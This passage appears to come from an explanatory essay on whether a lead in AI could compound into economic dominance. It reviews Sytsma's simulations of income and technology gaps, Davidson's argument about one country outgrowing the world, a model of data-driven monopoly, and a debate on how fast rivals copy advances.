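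$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\lambda_h h+\mu y$$

Here y is the gap in income, and the other letters stand for the strength of each effect:

- Each λ describes what a gap does by itself. A negative value means that it shrinks, because the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears in five years. If λ for technology is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI, and Sytsma counts this as an intelligence explosion.
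- β is how much a bloc learns from using AI.
- ρ is how much better technology helps a bloc to use AI more widely.
- τ slows the spread of AI when there isn't enough hardware to run it.
- μ is how much extra income goes into more hardware.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and both $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are negative. A lead in technology lets a bloc use more AI, and using more AI improves its technology. The lead widens if this loop is stronger than the two rates of decay:

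$$\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Two of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios fall on opposite sides of this line. The last row is worked out from the equations.

| | Development flywheel | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop, βρ | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 |
| Decay, $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |
| Gaps, if hardware stays plentiful | double about every year | halve about every four years |

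Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio between the blocs. A technology lead of 10% grows to 21% after one year, 46% after two and 114% after three. The leader pulls away faster the further ahead it gets, as in the growth rule with k above 1.

In practice, the leader would soon run short of hardware. It then learns only from the AI it can actually run, so the loop has to go through income and new hardware instead. If investment responds quickly, the lead widens when

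$$\beta\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

In the flywheel scenario, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead still widens, but the gaps now take about four and a half years to double. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader but doesn't necessarily stop the lead from widening, because the follower has less money to buy hardware. Slow investment also delays the leader, but it can't turn a widening gap into a shrinking one if hardware is plentiful.

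### A hundredfold gap in 20 years

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The ranges below cover the eight combinations.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gap closes over time | 20–24% |
| The gap widens, but to less than a hundredfold difference in income after 20 years | 16–38% |
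| Income differs by a hundredfold or more within 20 years | 39–62% |

To get a hundredfold lead in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than a stagnant follower. In the middle group, the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average after 20 years. A lead can therefore widen for decades without giving anyone much power.

A longer head start barely changed how often the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment was quick, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year head start.

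Nearly all the extreme gaps came from self-improving AI. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive $\lambda_x$. The loop through income and hardware produced 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone produced two. Explosions were also faster, averaging about ten years.

### What the percentages depend on

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for $\lambda_x$, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about 62% of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the rest. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 20% chance, and accepts all of Sytsma's other assumptions, should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, well below the 51% of runs that reached one.

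The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a rough calculation. Software progress in AI currently doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research quadruples this rate, which adds 4.2. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, which gives about 0.5.

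However, this is the rate at which the leader would pull away, while $\lambda_x$ is that rate divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. If $\lambda_x$ is 0.5, the leader pulls away more slowly than the calculation implies when the gap is smaller than 1, and faster when it is larger. At a gap of 4, where the leader's technology is 55 times as good, it would pull away four times as fast as the calculation implies.

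The lower limit may understate how quickly followers can copy. Sytsma based it on estimates of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, typically about 15% a year. A follower that only copied a steadily advancing leader would end up $1/|\lambda_x|$ years behind, which is 3.3 years at −0.30. Open-weight AI models have recently trailed the best models by about six months, which would imply a $\lambda_x$ of −2 if copying alone explained the lag. But their developers also do their own research, which partly explains why the lag is shorter, and a whole economy is harder to copy than a model.

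The value of $\lambda_x$ could change the result. With β and ρ at 0.5 and $\lambda_z$ at −0.225, the middle of their ranges, the strength of the loop is 0.25. The lead widens if $\lambda_x$ is −0.15, because decay is only 0.03, but shrinks if $\lambda_x$ is −2, because decay is 0.45. Sytsma acknowledges that no historical evidence supports the ranges of β and ρ, which both run from 0 to 1.

The model also leaves out several forces that have restrained large organisations. Coordination doesn't get harder and routines don't become more rigid as the leader grows. No newcomer can enter with a better idea, and no third bloc can join the follower. Sytsma also assumes that the leader's AI does what its owners want. Other omissions favour the follower, since the leader can't buy its challengers or use force against them.

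The model also assumes that copying does not become easier as the gap grows, though a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if copying did become easier, the gap would grow very large but eventually stop growing. For example, suppose the gap is measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, and grows by 15% a year, less five percentage points for each unit of the gap. It stops growing at 3 units, where the leader is about 20 times ahead. That could be enough to dominate the follower, but the follower would keep a constant share.

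### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still change the outcome once the leader's income was five times its own. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, restarted them at the fivefold point and applied one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on how quickly the leader can build infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

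| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial did poorly against explosions partly because Sytsma made its direct effect on them small. Even the strong version lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, while positive values of $\lambda_x$ range up to 0.50. The simulations don't include a policy that would make $\lambda_x$ negative by stopping the leader from using AI to improve AI. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

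Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it started early and much less often if it started later. It fits the runs without one less well, because tripling the strength of denial in those runs raised its success rate from 30% to 93%, and strong denial worked about equally well from any of the early starting points.

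### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In a Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth might then get faster as the economy gets larger. His charts set k to 2 in the growth rule, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

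With k at 2, even a small lead eventually becomes overwhelming, but only if output can multiply several hundred times before growth runs into some limit. Suppose one bloc has 51% of world output, another has 49%, and they don't trade. The larger bloc's share is 58% once it has grown tenfold, and 98% once it has grown a thousandfold.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so if the leader has 25% of world output, the others can form a bloc with 75% and grow faster. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could get there from about 25%, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He reckons a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

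No country can make everything it needs. The machines that print advanced chips, for example, come from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off from trade would have to work out how to build them. Davidson considers this a temporary setback. If output doubled every year or faster, a country might accept a severe slump to gain lasting dominance, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

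Davidson finds copying the strongest objection. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales. He thinks an alliance trying to outgrow its authoritarian rivals, or a small group that had seized power, might do so.

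A single company would find it harder still. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and had bought $1 trillion worth of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion worth. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, the company would have to double its stock every month. Davidson originally estimated that doubling would take about a year, so overtaking would take nine years. Rivals could build comparable AI long before then, and governments would have time to step in. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible.

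A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If each country claimed energy in space in proportion to its output, a country with 90% of world output could keep 90% of that energy even after others had copied all its technology.

### When users' data tips the market

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) look for a similar turning point in competition between AI companies. In their model, a better AI attracts more users, whose data then makes it better still. The outcome depends on how efficiently a company turns use into good training data, relative to how quickly that data goes out of date.

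In simulations with four companies, one company started with 10% more data than the others. When the ratio was below about 1.5, its advantage faded and the market settled into four equal shares. Above that, it ended up with a monopoly, however much the others invested.

The real ratio could be above or below the turning point. Zhang and Zhang use 1.2 as their normal case, but they chose that value to be below the turning point and did not measure it. If Goldstein and Salib are right that users' data now matters little for improving models, the real ratio would be low.

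A simulation result also contradicts the theory behind the threshold. In the model, a company that falls behind loses value faster. The formula for the threshold treats this penalty as a force that keeps the market balanced, so removing it should make a monopoly more likely. When Zhang and Zhang removed it from their simulation, the market became stable instead. The threshold of 1.5 is therefore best seen as a property of one simulation.

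### How much AI could speed up AI research

The most important number in Sytsma's model is $\lambda_x$, which depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. It would be much lower than he assumes if AI sped up only part of the research. For example, if experiments took up half of a laboratory's research time and AI made them twice as fast, the research as a whole would be 1.33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In Sytsma's calculation, that would give a $\lambda_x$ of about 0.06 instead of 0.5.

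AI that did all of the research could have a far larger effect. Sytsma's figure of four times comes from a range of three to six, which would give a $\lambda_x$ between 0.35 and almost 0.9.

A speed-up that everyone can buy doesn't widen the gap between a leader and a follower. $\lambda_x$ is positive only if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's AI speeds up the follower's, and by enough to outweigh copying. Even a short lag could matter if AI improves quickly. Suppose AI becomes twice as efficient at choosing experiments every three months. A follower whose AI is six months older would then be only a quarter as efficient as the leader at choosing experiments, unless it could copy the leader's advances sooner.

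### How fast advances reach rivals

In the comments on the Forethought article, Kokotajlo and Davidson debated how fast rivals could copy a leader's advances. Kokotajlo argued that people would copy at a human pace, however fast the leader's AI was inventing. If a rival needs two years to take a product apart and learn to make it, a leader advancing at 100 times the normal speed will have made 200 years' worth of progress by the time the copy is ready.

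Davidson replied that the rival would have AI too. If its AI does the copying 100 times as fast as people, the job takes about a week, and the leader makes only two years' worth of progress meanwhile. If its AI is only ten times as fast, copying takes about ten weeks and the leader gains 20 years. The two agreed that the outcome depends heavily on how good the rival's AI is. In *AI 2027*, a forecast Kokotajlo co-wrote, when the leader's software progress is 100 times as fast as normal, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during an explosion might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

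Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagreed about how much a leader could do alone. Kokotajlo thought even a small country with a six-month lead might outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson expected companies such as ASML to demand a large share of the profits, or to wait six months and work with the runner-up. He also expected other governments to tax factories on their soil. If the explosion in software ended years before the new industry could be built, followers would also have time to obtain AI of similar quality.

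Past technologies have leaked at very different speeds. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out designs and expertise. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to make a bomb. In AI, a public announcement alone can help rivals. Davidson notes that when OpenAI presented its o1 model, a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time made similar systems much easier to build.

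If AI replaced an AI laboratory's researchers, fewer people would know its secrets, so the laboratory could become harder to spy on, although a thief could still copy the model itself. Nobody can yet observe whether copying speeds up along with invention. If AI progress became ten times as fast and followers still trailed by six months, their lag would be equivalent to five years at today's pace.
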